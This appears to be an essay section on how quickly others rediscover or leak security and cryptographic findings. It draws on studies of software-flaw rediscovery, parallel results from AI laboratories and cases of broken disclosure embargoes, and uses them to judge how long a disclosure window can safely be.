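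Schneier also points out that a result can astonish cryptographers without coming close to breaking real traffic. Publishing such a result gives attackers little they can use immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they found pose no immediate threat to the public, which suggests that their results may be of this kind. But other researchers can build on a published method, and attacks on ciphers tend to improve. The companies may be withholding their methods for that reason.

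The joint statement doesn't make clear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, the time between the two discoveries would be one direct measurement of how long such a secret lasts, but the companies have also withheld the discovery dates.

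## How soon someone else finds the same thing

How long a finding stays secret depends on who else is looking and with what tools. Researchers have tried to measure this for software flaws since 2005, but their estimates of the chance that someone else finds a flaw within 90 days differ by a factor of more than ten. For cryptography, mathematics and AI research, the only evidence is individual cases, some very recent.

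### Software flaws before AI tools

In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that software contains so many flaws that two people will rarely find the same one. If so, reporting flaws may do more harm than good, because each patch alerts attackers to a flaw they would probably never have found. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, tested the premise against Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes credit more than one person with reporting a flaw. At least two people had independently reported 14 (7.7%) of the 182 flaws for which Microsoft gave credit from 2002 to 2004.

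That count covers only the time Microsoft spent making a patch, usually less than three months, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is out. It also relies on Microsoft naming every reporter, which it may not have done. Microsoft took more than 90 days to patch eight of the 14 flaws, including one that took 758. This is consistent with a longer wait giving more people time to find the flaw, but 14 cases are too few to prove it.

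In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), RAND Corporation researchers Ablon and Bogart studied software flaws that the finders wanted to use. A private group of exploit developers shared information on about 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and the researchers counted how many of the underlying flaws someone else later found and made public. This happened to 5.76% of the group's stock in the median year and 0.87% in the median 90-day period. Over the whole 14 years, the figure was about 40%.

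If the risk is the same every day, a yearly chance p becomes a 90-day chance of:

1 − (1 − p)^(90/365)

At an even pace, a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year is about 1.4% over three months, somewhat more than the 0.87% that Ablon and Bogart measured. The difference probably comes from their use of medians. In many short periods nobody rediscovered anything, which lowers the median, and for 30-day periods the median is zero.

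The yearly figure may be too low for a similar reason. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit like these lasts 6.9 years on average before an outsider finds the flaw. If the daily risk is constant, outsiders find about 13.5% of the flaws each year, or 3.5% every 90 days. That yearly rate is more than twice the headline rate, though both come from the same collection. The 6.9-year estimate uses only the 127 exploits with exact dates, which may explain part of the gap. People still quote the lower rate. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), for example, cite it in *SoK*, a review of what AI can do in this field, to explain why a 90-day wait once seemed safe.

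*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found much higher rates in the records of four open-source programs. At least two separate parties had reported 340 of the 2,679 mostly serious flaws, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for the Android phone system and 3.5% for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. Within three months of the first report, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws.

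These are corrected figures. The first version of the paper, which Schneier (2017) announced in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, put the Chrome and Firefox rates about three percentage points higher. Its authors had relied on the "duplicate" label in Chrome's database, but some of those duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system reporting a crash twice or from one person filing two reports. For the revision, they checked the Chrome records by hand and kept only the duplicates that involved two different parties.

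The corrected records still miss some rediscoveries. In 2014, two teams found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, after it had been in the code for years. OpenSSL's records credit only one of the teams, so this well-known double discovery isn't among the 340.

### Why the estimates disagree

Herr and colleagues' 90-day rates for Chrome and Android are about 7 and 14 times the 1.4% implied by RAND's yearly figure. The difference matters a lot to a company with many flaws to fix. Google had 287 serious Android flaws on record for 2016, and it should expect others to have found 17 of them if the rate is 6%, or 63 if it is 21.9%.

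The studies counted different kinds of flaws. BUSBY's developers wanted flaws they could build a reliable attack on, and had good reason to look where others didn't. Some of Chrome's bug reports come from reward hunters and automated tools, which tend to find the easier flaws. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two severity grades.

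The two teams also counted different second finders. Ablon and Bogart could detect a rediscovery only if it became public, so an intelligence agency that found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet would not appear in their data. Herr and colleagues could detect only people who told the software's maker before the patch came out. Neither team observed an attacker finding a flaw and telling nobody, which is the event that matters most for a publication window.

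The two studies also differed in what they counted as the same flaw. Microsoft sometimes combined two related flaws into one entry, which would inflate Ozment's count of rediscoveries. Herr and colleagues excluded some reports that the Chrome team had marked as duplicates but could not reproduce, which may have lowered their count.

The time spans differ as well. Herr and colleagues describe their figures as yearly rates, but they measured the share of flaws that a second party reported before the fix. A software maker that patches quickly therefore appears to have few rediscoveries, however many people are looking for flaws.

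In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The first-month rate was 6.9% for Chrome and 13.9% for Android, whereas a constant risk over the three months would have given 3.3% and 7.2%. Perhaps some flaws are easy to find and are rediscovered early, so the risk is lower for those that remain. Or perhaps the count drops because the makers have patched many of the flaws by then. We can't tell from these data which explanation is right, and only the first would let a team whose finding has stayed secret for a month worry less about the second month.

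Some people who found a bug second may also have had a hint. Herr and colleagues point out that anyone following the public work of well-known bug hunters in 2017, including Silvanovich, would have guessed that Microsoft's malware scanner was a promising place to look.

### Software in 2026

Ozment listed several reasons why two people might find the same flaw. For example, they might use similar tools, or someone might have just discovered a new type of flaw, prompting others to look for more examples. AI has made the first reason much stronger, because many people who look for flaws now use one of a few language models.

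The most specific recent figure comes from Samba, an open-source file-sharing program. During the debate that Stanley began among open-source maintainers, Samba developer Bagnall (2026) wrote that "maybe a third of valid security bugs" were now being reported more than once. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, reported that separate groups using language models were finding the same flaws within the embargo period. Greg KH replied that the Linux kernel was getting duplicate reports within the few days it took to merge a fix.

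Bagnall's figure is an impression rather than a count, and it has no time period. The high rate in the exposure model assumes that a third of flaws have a duplicate within 90 days, but the real period could be shorter or longer. Other projects may also see fewer duplicates. ROI AI, the bug reporter who objected to OpenStack's openness, wrote that he had sent about a dozen flaws to one major project and had not been told that any was a duplicate. If a third of all flaws had duplicates, the chance of 12 without one would be below 1%. At Herr and colleagues' overall rate of 12.7%, it would be about 20%. However, the project may have found duplicates without telling him.

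Anthropic and Google are better placed to measure the rate of rediscovery, but their public figures don't include it. Anthropic cited rising rediscovery when it shortened its deadlines but gave no number. The company's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) counts 5,087 flaws reported to open-source projects by 2 November, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of them. The dashboard's total of confirmed flaws includes an unstated number that other people had already reported. The "duplicate" label in its list doesn't show how many, because it means that Anthropic's own search found the same flaw twice, according to the company's *About this dashboard* (2026).

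That leaves roughly 4,450 reported flaws without a known patch. If all of them are real, other people would find about 60 within 90 days at RAND's rate and nearly 1,500 at Samba's.

Anthropic's list could make a much better measurement possible. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a short code that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check later that the details haven't changed. If Google and OpenAI kept similar lists with reliable dates, outsiders could compare them once the flaws were public, and see how often two companies had found the same flaw and how much time passed between the discoveries.

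Google reported that Chrome had received more bug reports by March 2026 than in all of 2025. According to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*, Google then changed its reward programme to favour findings that add to what its internal AI tools already catch. This suggests that outside reports overlapped considerably with Google's own findings, though Google may also have wanted fewer reports of any kind.

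David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested directly whether AI models could find flaws that another model had found. They chose six flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, or had very probably found, and gave each of three other models the right file and three tries at each flaw. The models succeeded in 6 of 54 tries and found two of the six flaws. One model also found a third flaw while looking for a different one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had five of the six successes. When a model failed, it was usually because it settled early on some other suspicious piece of code in the same file.

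This was a small trial, with each stage limited to 15 minutes and all 54 attempts together costing about $150. The version names David and Gervais list for the Claude and Kimi models seem to date from mid-2025, so two of the three models were probably old by the time of the test. A better-funded attacker with a newer model would surely do better, but nobody can tell from this experiment by how much.

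*HoF-Bench* (2026) reports that models below the top tier could rediscover most of a set of real flaws first found by AI, though no single run found most of them. Repeating the scan found more flaws, and dividing the same number of scans among different models found more still, because the models overlook different things. If one scan in ten finds a flaw, and the scans are independent, 22 scans have a 90% chance of finding it.

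Both tests gave the models the right files, while a real attacker has to search the whole program. But a hint about where the flaw is, such as an announcement that names the affected component, would remove much of that work.

### Second defenders and attackers

Every duplicate in these records comes from somebody who reported the flaw, so the records provide little direct evidence about attackers. A rough calculation shows that attackers' chance of finding the same flaw depends heavily on how much they search. Suppose honest finders turn up at random and a third of flaws have at least one besides the first. Each flaw then has about 0.41 extra finders on average. If attackers are equally skilled and together search a tenth as hard as honest finders, they will find about 4% of the flaws in the same period, compared with a third if they search just as hard.

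In the exposure model, a 90-day wait with a slow notified group started to do harm once attackers had about a one in five chance of getting the finding. At Samba's rate, attackers would reach that point by searching a little over half as hard as honest finders do. Nobody knows whether they search that hard. Their effort probably varies a great deal by target, since criminals gain more from breaking into web servers than from breaking a program that draws charts.

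Public records offer some indirect evidence. Lbath and colleagues examined more than 300,000 published flaws from the past decade. In 2026 disclosures more than doubled, and reports of severe flaws that had survived ten years or longer in widely used code became several times more frequent. This is a good reason to distrust the old rediscovery rates, because people were now finding flaws that many searchers had missed for a decade.

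Lbath and colleagues also found that the time from disclosure to attack hadn't noticeably changed. If attackers already had many of the flaws when they became public, one would expect that time to shrink. But records of attacks can miss quiet ones on a few valuable targets, which is how a careful attacker would use a secret flaw.

### Scientific discoveries and secret cryptography

A weakness in a cipher is more like a scientific discovery than like a bug in a web server, and scientists have long known that they often make the same discovery independently. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that this is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 discoveries that were each made independently by more than one scientist. Of these, 179 had two discoverers and the rest had three or more. A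 collection like this can't be used to calculate how often discoveries are repeated, because it leaves out the ones that nobody repeated. It also leaves out scientists who were close to a result and stopped when somebody else published it.

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found cleaner evidence in structural biology. Researchers in that field deposit a protein's structure in a shared database, which usually keeps it private until they publish. If two teams deposit the same structure before either deposit becomes public, neither can have copied it from the other's publication. Hill and Stein used such cases to study what happens to scientists who lose a race. These races occur partly because everyone in the field knows which proteins are important, just as cryptographers know which ciphers are worth attacking.

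The best-documented secret in cryptography lasted between two and seven years before others found the same ideas. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that public-key cryptography was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks devised a practical system in 1973, and in 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key. GCHQ did not make this work public until 1997.

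By the time GCHQ disclosed its work on public-key cryptography, the same ideas had been in use around the world for years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general concept in 1976, along with a key agreement method essentially the same as Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA, which is nearly identical to Cocks's system. GCHQ kept its work secret for 27 years, but others found the general idea in less than seven years, Cocks's system in about four, and Williamson's method in about two.

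IBM kept a powerful way to attack many ciphers secret for around 15 years before other researchers found it. Its team already knew about the method, called differential cryptanalysis, when it designed DES, the US encryption standard of the 1970s. The team kept the method secret after discussions with the US National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it in the late 1980s, and in 1994 the IBM cryptographer Don Coppersmith confirmed that his team had known of it since 1974.

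These cases come from a period when few people outside governments and a handful of companies worked on cryptography. They are also a biased sample, because historians can study only secrets somebody later revealed.

### Parallel results from AI laboratories

AI laboratories have recently reached the same mathematical results within days or weeks of one another. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard a certain logic problem is. Anthropic also posted a refutation and dated its model's discovery of the main algorithm to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. If that date is right, Anthropic can't have learned the algorithm from OpenAI's paper. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem.

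Release dates are poor evidence of when each company made its discovery. A company may hold a finished proof for weeks, or hurry to publish when it hears that a rival has one. Either company may also have heard rumours before it started work.

A rumour clearly played a part in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and whether their solutions can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher working in a private capacity, had spent almost a year on closely related problems with the help of AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Willison (2026), they had a breakthrough on 15 August, and OpenAI then heard that somebody at Anthropic had solved a major problem.

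Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) that OpenAI started work on 1 September, after its researchers heard that two Millennium problems had been solved. The Next Web reported that about 10,000 AI agents then proved in some 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars, that solutions of the three-dimensional equations can break down. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American (2026) that the company "did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models".

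OpenAI had a proof less than a week after deciding to try, though its result wasn't quite the same and it had a stronger model and far more computing power. The discovery also wasn't fully independent, because a rumour had led OpenAI to think an attempt was worthwhile. If a laboratory keeps its method secret but reveals that it has solved something important, a well-funded rival will probably need days or weeks to solve it too.

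A second laboratory may also be able to find a result but not have tried. In May 2026 OpenAI's model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* reports that Anthropic staff then gave the problem to Mythos, which also solved it, often by a different route. The staff already knew that a solution existed, which helps. But Anthropic's Sholto Douglas saw "serious overhang" in the result, meaning that models can already make discoveries nobody has asked them for. Another laboratory may therefore rediscover a finding as soon as it gives a model the problem, even if nobody has done so for months.

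Few attackers can run 10,000 agents on an unreleased model, so for most of them a more relevant measure is how soon they can download a comparable model for free. Once they download it, its maker can no longer refuse or monitor their requests. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. Ee and Kraprayoon had earlier estimated eight months. Lbath and colleagues also estimated a delay of months for the ability to find and confirm software flaws without human help.

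The lag before someone else finds the same thing starts when a company releases its model. A finding made with an unreleased model may stay secret longer, but the company can shorten that time by describing its work, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

### How long a window each rate supports

In the exposure model, a notified group that works a tenth as fast as the public should wait only until there is a one in ten chance that attackers have the finding. The table shows when each rate reaches that limit, on the pessimistic assumption that whoever finds it second is an attacker.

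| Evidence | Chance that someone else finds it within 90 days | Time until the chance reaches one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median yearly rate | 1.4% | About 21 months |
| Ablon and Bogart, average life of 6.9 years | 3.5% | About 9 months |
| Ozment, Microsoft | 7.7%, if a patch took 90 days | About 4 months |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 9.5% | About 3 months |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 20.2% | Less than 1 month |
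| Bagnall, Samba in 2026 | 33%, if the duplicates came within 90 days | 23 days |

On the older evidence, 90 days was a cautious limit for the kind of flaw that BUSBY collected, about right for Chrome, and already too long for Android if the defenders were slow. At Samba's rate, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw is 33% over 90 days, 13% over 30 days and 6% over the 14 days that Linux distributors allow. These figures support the 30-day limits that Anthropic and Project Zero are moving to. A window much longer than the repair takes is hard to justify for kernel bugs that several people report within days.

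Two conditions could justify a longer wait at the same rate of rediscovery. If the notified group works half as fast as the public, the wait can last until the chance that someone else has found the same flaw reaches one half, which takes about five months at Samba's rate. If attackers find flaws only a tenth as often as honest reporters, the wait can last nearly eight months even for a slow group.

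The history of GCHQ and IBM would support an estimate of several years before someone else finds the same weakness in cryptography. Recent results from AI laboratories suggest a much shorter time, perhaps weeks for a rival laboratory that knows there is something to find, and three to eight months for people who have to wait for a downloadable model. These estimates are guesses from a handful of cases, but Anthropic and OpenAI, which separately found the weaknesses they are now withholding, would be unwise to plan on having years.

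## How often findings leak before release

A finding can also reach attackers through the people who already know it. Someone may pass on the content, a published fix may reveal it, or outsiders may learn only that there is something to find and go looking for it. All of these count as leaks if they happen before the planned release. We can learn a fair amount from the known cases about how leaks happen, but very little about how often they do.

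### When the content escapes

Sometimes a member of the notified group makes a mistake. In November 2023 the firmware maker Phoenix Technologies published its notice about LogoFAIL eight days before the agreed date, then took it down. LogoFAIL is a set of flaws in the code that displays a computer's start-up logo. jericho.blog lists this early release among about half a dozen broken embargoes since 2017. The list also includes SegmentSmack, a 2018 flaw in how computers handle network traffic, whose embargo failed among the several companies that were meant to publish together.

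The same post argues that an embargo between two companies is much more likely to hold than one among twenty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each company has a 2% chance of leaking during the window and that they leak independently. The chance of at least one leak is 4% with two companies and 33% with twenty. A couple of dozen people may see the report at each company, including developers, security staff, managers and lawyers, or about 480 people across twenty companies. For a 90% chance that none of them leaks, each person's chance of leaking can be no higher than about 1 in 4,600.

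Even at the low rediscovery rate, eleven companies, each with a 2% chance of leaking the finding, would give attackers about a one in five chance of getting it early. In the exposure model, a 90-day wait stops reducing harm at that point if the notified group is slow. The group should therefore include only companies that can protect somebody.

Deliberate leaks are harder to prove. Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws shortly before it releases patches, so that they can prepare their products to block attacks. In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest. Microsoft notified the security companies in late June and early July and released patches on 8 July, but it later dated the first attempted attacks to 7 July. Attackers, including groups that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state, went on to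 break into several hundred organisations. Microsoft investigated whether one of the security companies had leaked the details.

The first attempted attacks came before the patches, so it is natural to suspect a leak from the programme. But the contest's organisers had announced in May that SharePoint had been hacked and roughly what type of flaws were involved, and a skilled attacker could have worked from that information. After 8 July attackers could also study the patches, which were incomplete. Microsoft changed the programme in August, although it had not publicly proved a leak. Partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer receive sample attack code, only a general description when the patch came out.

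An earlier leak from the same programme was easier to trace. In March 2012 attack code for a Windows flaw appeared on a Chinese website, and Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognised data in it that he had written for his private report. Microsoft expelled a Chinese firewall company from the programme two months later. To make leaks traceable, discoverers could give each member a slightly different version of the details. Similarly, the US patent office has every reader of a sensitive application sign for it.

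The Chinese law behind Microsoft's change took effect in September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The law also restricts publishing a flaw before a fix exists and forbids sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, concluded in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with bodies connected to China's main civilian intelligence service.

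For companies covered by the law, an embargo that excludes the Chinese government can therefore last two days at most. Late in 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company followed good security practice by privately reporting Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used open-source software, to the volunteers who maintain the software. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told it about the flaw. Other governments may also learn of flaws through spying or voluntary reports from companies, but few have put such a short deadline into law.

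### When a fix gives the content away

Anyone who can read code can see from a software fix what the developers changed, and often why. In 2017 the researcher Mathy Vanhoef found KRACK, a weakness in the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks. The makers of affected products planned to announce their fixes together on 16 October, but the developers of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, released theirs on 30 August. Vanhoef says they had objected to holding back a finished fix, and he had agreed that they could release it quietly. He later called this a bad decision and said that in future he would notify OpenBSD closer to the end of an embargo. His account is milder than that of jericho.blog, which blames the developers for disregarding everyone else.

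As far as anyone knows, no outsider worked out KRACK from the early fix in those seven weeks. Meltdown and Spectre did leak. Their discoverers and the chip makers had agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, but Linux developers were working in public on the main defence against Meltdown. People grew curious because the developers were rushing through a large change that would slow computers down, with little explanation. In late December an engineer at the chip maker AMD asked them to exempt his company's chips. His one-sentence explanation of why those chips didn't need the change suggested what was wrong with the others. Reporters pieced much of the story together on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, six days early.

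The "Dirty Frag" embargo of May 2026 failed in a similar way. Hyunwoo Kim had found two flaws that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take complete control of it. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), he reported them privately to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to the public mailing list where developers discuss networking code. On 7 May he gave the details to the closed list that Linux distributors use, under an embargo due to end five days later.

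The embargo lasted less than a day. Brad Spengler, a security researcher, had posted a link to one of the public fixes without comment. People who follow him take such posts as a sign that a change repairs a security flaw. A researcher called _SiCk followed the link, worked out the flaw and published a way to exploit it. He had no inside knowledge and, by his own account, had not known of any embargo. With one flaw public, the distributors agreed that Kim should publish everything, although one of the two flaws still had no patch.

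The embargo began about a week after the information it was supposed to protect had become publicly available. Probably the only way to avoid this is to write and test the repair in private and publish it everywhere at once. That goes against how Linux developers normally work, and a repair tested by fewer people is more likely to be faulty.

Many people besides Spengler watch for such changes, and AI has made this much easier to do. If Silvanovich is right that attackers can now exploit a flaw almost as soon as its patch appears, one early fix endangers the customers of every slower company. Suppose each company releases its fix as soon as it is ready, the fastest on day 10 and the slowest on day 60. The slowest company's customers are then exposed for 50 days, much as if the discoverers had published on day 10.

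Silvanovich also wants companies to plan how to protect users without a patch, for instance by temporarily switching off the faulty part of a program. But an unexplained instruction to switch something off is also a hint about where the flaw is.

### The lattice papers: two weeks of rumour

Anthropic's lattice papers are the best-documented recent case in which the existence of a finding leaked. Much of what outsiders know about the period before release comes from Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. According to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-generated summary of his account, about 20 specialists in lattice cryptography met at MIT, and Anthropic then sent out a package of roughly 26 results produced by one of its unreleased models. CIRG, the group that reviewed the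 results, dates this to 16 November.

Anthropic first meant to publish on Wednesday 25 November. It moved the release to Friday because of Thanksgiving, and then to the following Monday. The rumours began to spread quickly in those five days.

Scott Aaronson, a well-known computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his blog on a Wednesday that he was "virtually certain" AI laboratories were withholding cryptographic "bombshells". *Nature* ran a story about a possible breakthrough the next day. By Saturday, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) was describing intense speculation about what the companies might be withholding, including a solution to P versus NP. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* reports that employees posted vaguely on social media and that researchers claimed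 to have seen the findings.

Steve Weis, who worked at Anthropic, then posted a link to the review group's new website (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). Weis replied that the group was independent and that he had not meant the post as an announcement or a hint. But the site listed 21 eminent cryptographers and a statement marked "Forthcoming", which added to the speculation.

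By Sunday the most popular rumour was that somebody had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reported that Elon Musk had heard from "a few people" that a laboratory might have done it. On Monday Germany's federal cybersecurity agency said its experts were intensively examining the claim, although no one has shown that such an attack exists.

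Part of the real content got out that same day. Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known about the paper. But anyone can guess a title, compute its hash and see whether it matches. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* how Michael DeBono used two AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long string of random characters to the title before hashing it.

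The leaked title described a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. A specialist would have recognized a major theoretical result that needed a kind of computer nobody has built, so in this case the leak was more reassuring than the secrecy had been. Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way*, made much the same point about the papers themselves, which came out later that day.

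The attack is "quasi-polynomial", meaning that the number of steps it needs grows far more slowly than exponentially with the size of the problem, n. An exponential attack might take 2^n steps and a quasi-polynomial one n^(log n). With logarithms to base 2, raising n from 256 to 1,024 takes the first from 2^256 steps to 2^1024, but the second only from 2^64 to 2^100. These formulas leave out constant factors, which are enormous in Anthropic's attack. CIRG estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of the current standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits. The designers of those standards also increase security by adding components of a fixed size, while the attack's advantage appears when each component grows.

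Drake blamed the rumours on carelessness. He thought too many people knew about the review, and that they should have discussed it on an encrypted chat service instead of Slack. He still thought the review had done more good than harm. By his account, Anthropic lowered its estimate of the number of operations the attack required from about 2^10,000 to about 2^1000 as publication approached. CIRG thought the true number was still well above that.

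Aaronson wondered why Anthropic had not released the paper once the rumours began, since it posed no immediate threat. The results offered attackers nothing practical, so secrecy was protecting very little by then. Anthropic may have wanted the review group's assessment to appear on the same day, which would have been a reason to wait a little. But publishing the paper on the Friday, with a short note from two or three of the reviewers, would probably have spared everyone a weekend of rumours. Widespread rumour is a good reason to release a result like this one.

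Aaronson also faced a problem that no choice of chat service would solve. Readers asked him directly whether something was going on, and he refused to lie to them. People accused him of spreading panic. Anyone in his position can deny the truth, confirm it, or decline to answer, but declining reveals that something is going on if they normally answer such questions. Intelligence agencies avoid this by refusing to confirm or deny anything, even false claims. Academics who talk about their field all day can't easily adopt that policy for two weeks.

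### The weaknesses that remain secret

The other cryptographic finding of late 2026 stayed out of the news for longer. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies gave no details and said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not tell whether the agencies were referring to the lattice papers from two days before. There were signs that they were not. The National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three agencies, spoke of several companies, and its accompanying advice left the lattice-based standards unchanged. In that advice, the NSA also told operators of sensitive government systems to find and remove several older encryption methods, but it did not claim that anyone had weakened them.

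On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the two matters were unrelated. Their researchers had found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies have since restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) supplied some of the missing history. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the government's centre for AI standards that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled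 encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the NSA was also considering tighter restrictions.

"The secret held for months," VandeHei wrote. If the talks began between late June and late September, it held for between ten weeks and five months before the agencies' announcement. But the talks may have started with discussion of general progress, so the weaknesses may have been known for a shorter time. Their discovery dates are still secret. VandeHei names no sources, and Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, notes that The Next Web had not verified his account.

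This secret may also have leaked in part without anyone recognising it. When Aaronson wrote about bombshells on 25 November, he didn't say that they all concerned lattices. Five days later, with the lattice result out, he still couldn't dismiss the rumours of something worse, though he had no specific information and couldn't trace their source. The claim that RSA had been broken may have been a wild exaggeration of the lattice papers, as it appeared, or a garbled version of this secret, and people outside the companies can't tell which.

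The secret held only in the sense that the details stayed out of the press. The smaller circle very likely helped, since a few companies and an intelligence agency are better at keeping secrets than 20 academics on Slack. But the lack of press reports doesn't rule out theft, because a government that had stolen the method would have every reason to keep quiet about it. The officials worried, among other things, that China might steal the work, and Constantin cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers.

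Rivals can also infer from the partial disclosure more than that weaknesses exist. VandeHei's report gives them reason to think that a leading laboratory may mainly need more computing power to carry out a practical attack. A well-funded rival might treat the December announcements as OpenAI treated the Navier–Stokes rumour. If the announcements raised the rediscovery rate from the low estimate to the high one, the best wait for a slow notified group would fall from about 21 months to 23 days.

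The agencies had little choice about revealing some of this. Thousands of organisations have to replace their cryptography, and they won't do it quickly unless somebody tells them what to replace and that it is urgent. A software company can often prepare a patch in private and explain it afterwards, but asking thousands of organisations to replace their cryptography reveals that something is wrong with it. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected. That probably shortened the time the finding stayed secret, but it gave defenders outside the notified group their first chance to start work.

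### Silence as a signal

Stopping publication entirely can also give a secret away. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside cause, and they published a short notice in an American journal. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how other scientists had responded, but he found no response. American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and the leading physicists who used to write them had stopped publishing.

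In April 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin to urge him to build an atomic bomb, because he had concluded that the Americans were secretly working on one. Flerov had no access to secrets, but he knew the field well enough to notice that fission papers were missing from the journals. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold these papers back, and many journals recorded when each one arrived so that its authors could claim credit after the war. Flerov's letter was only one of the things that led to the Soviet project, since Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research by the time he wrote.

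People now watch AI laboratories in much the same way. Basu and Sabin report that the pace of published mathematical results led observers to suspect that the companies were holding back many more. A company that regularly publishes attacks on ciphers, as Anthropic did in July, and then stops for no obvious reason would raise the same suspicion. Laboratories can make silence less informative by publishing on a fixed schedule or by never explaining why a paper is late.

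Greater openness about harmless results can make leaks more likely. CIRG has urged AI laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they spent on each. Cryptographers would find this very useful. But if a laboratory lists nine systems that resisted and leaves out a tenth that everyone uses, readers will suspect that the tenth did not resist. The laboratory could delay the whole list until it can discuss all ten systems, but that would also delay the good news about the other nine.

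### Why nobody can calculate a leak rate

The leak rate is the share of embargoes that leak before the agreed release date. Writers like the one behind jericho.blog collect the failures, but hardly anyone counts the embargoes that hold. Half a dozen failures in nine years would be a high rate for ten embargoes but a very low one for ten thousand. Software companies coordinate a great many repairs, so most ordinary embargoes probably hold, but those involving dozens of companies may leak much more often than average.

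The number of leaks is also uncertain. An attacker who learns of a secret flaw and uses it sparingly leaves no sign that it leaked, and if the attack is discovered, investigators may attribute it to independent rediscovery. The SharePoint case shows how hard it is to tell a leak from a rediscovery. It can be unclear whether an embargo was broken even when nobody is hiding anything. For example, jericho.blog describes a fix by the computer maker Dell that linked to a notice from AMD. Dell may have released the fix early, or somebody may have attached the wrong reference number.

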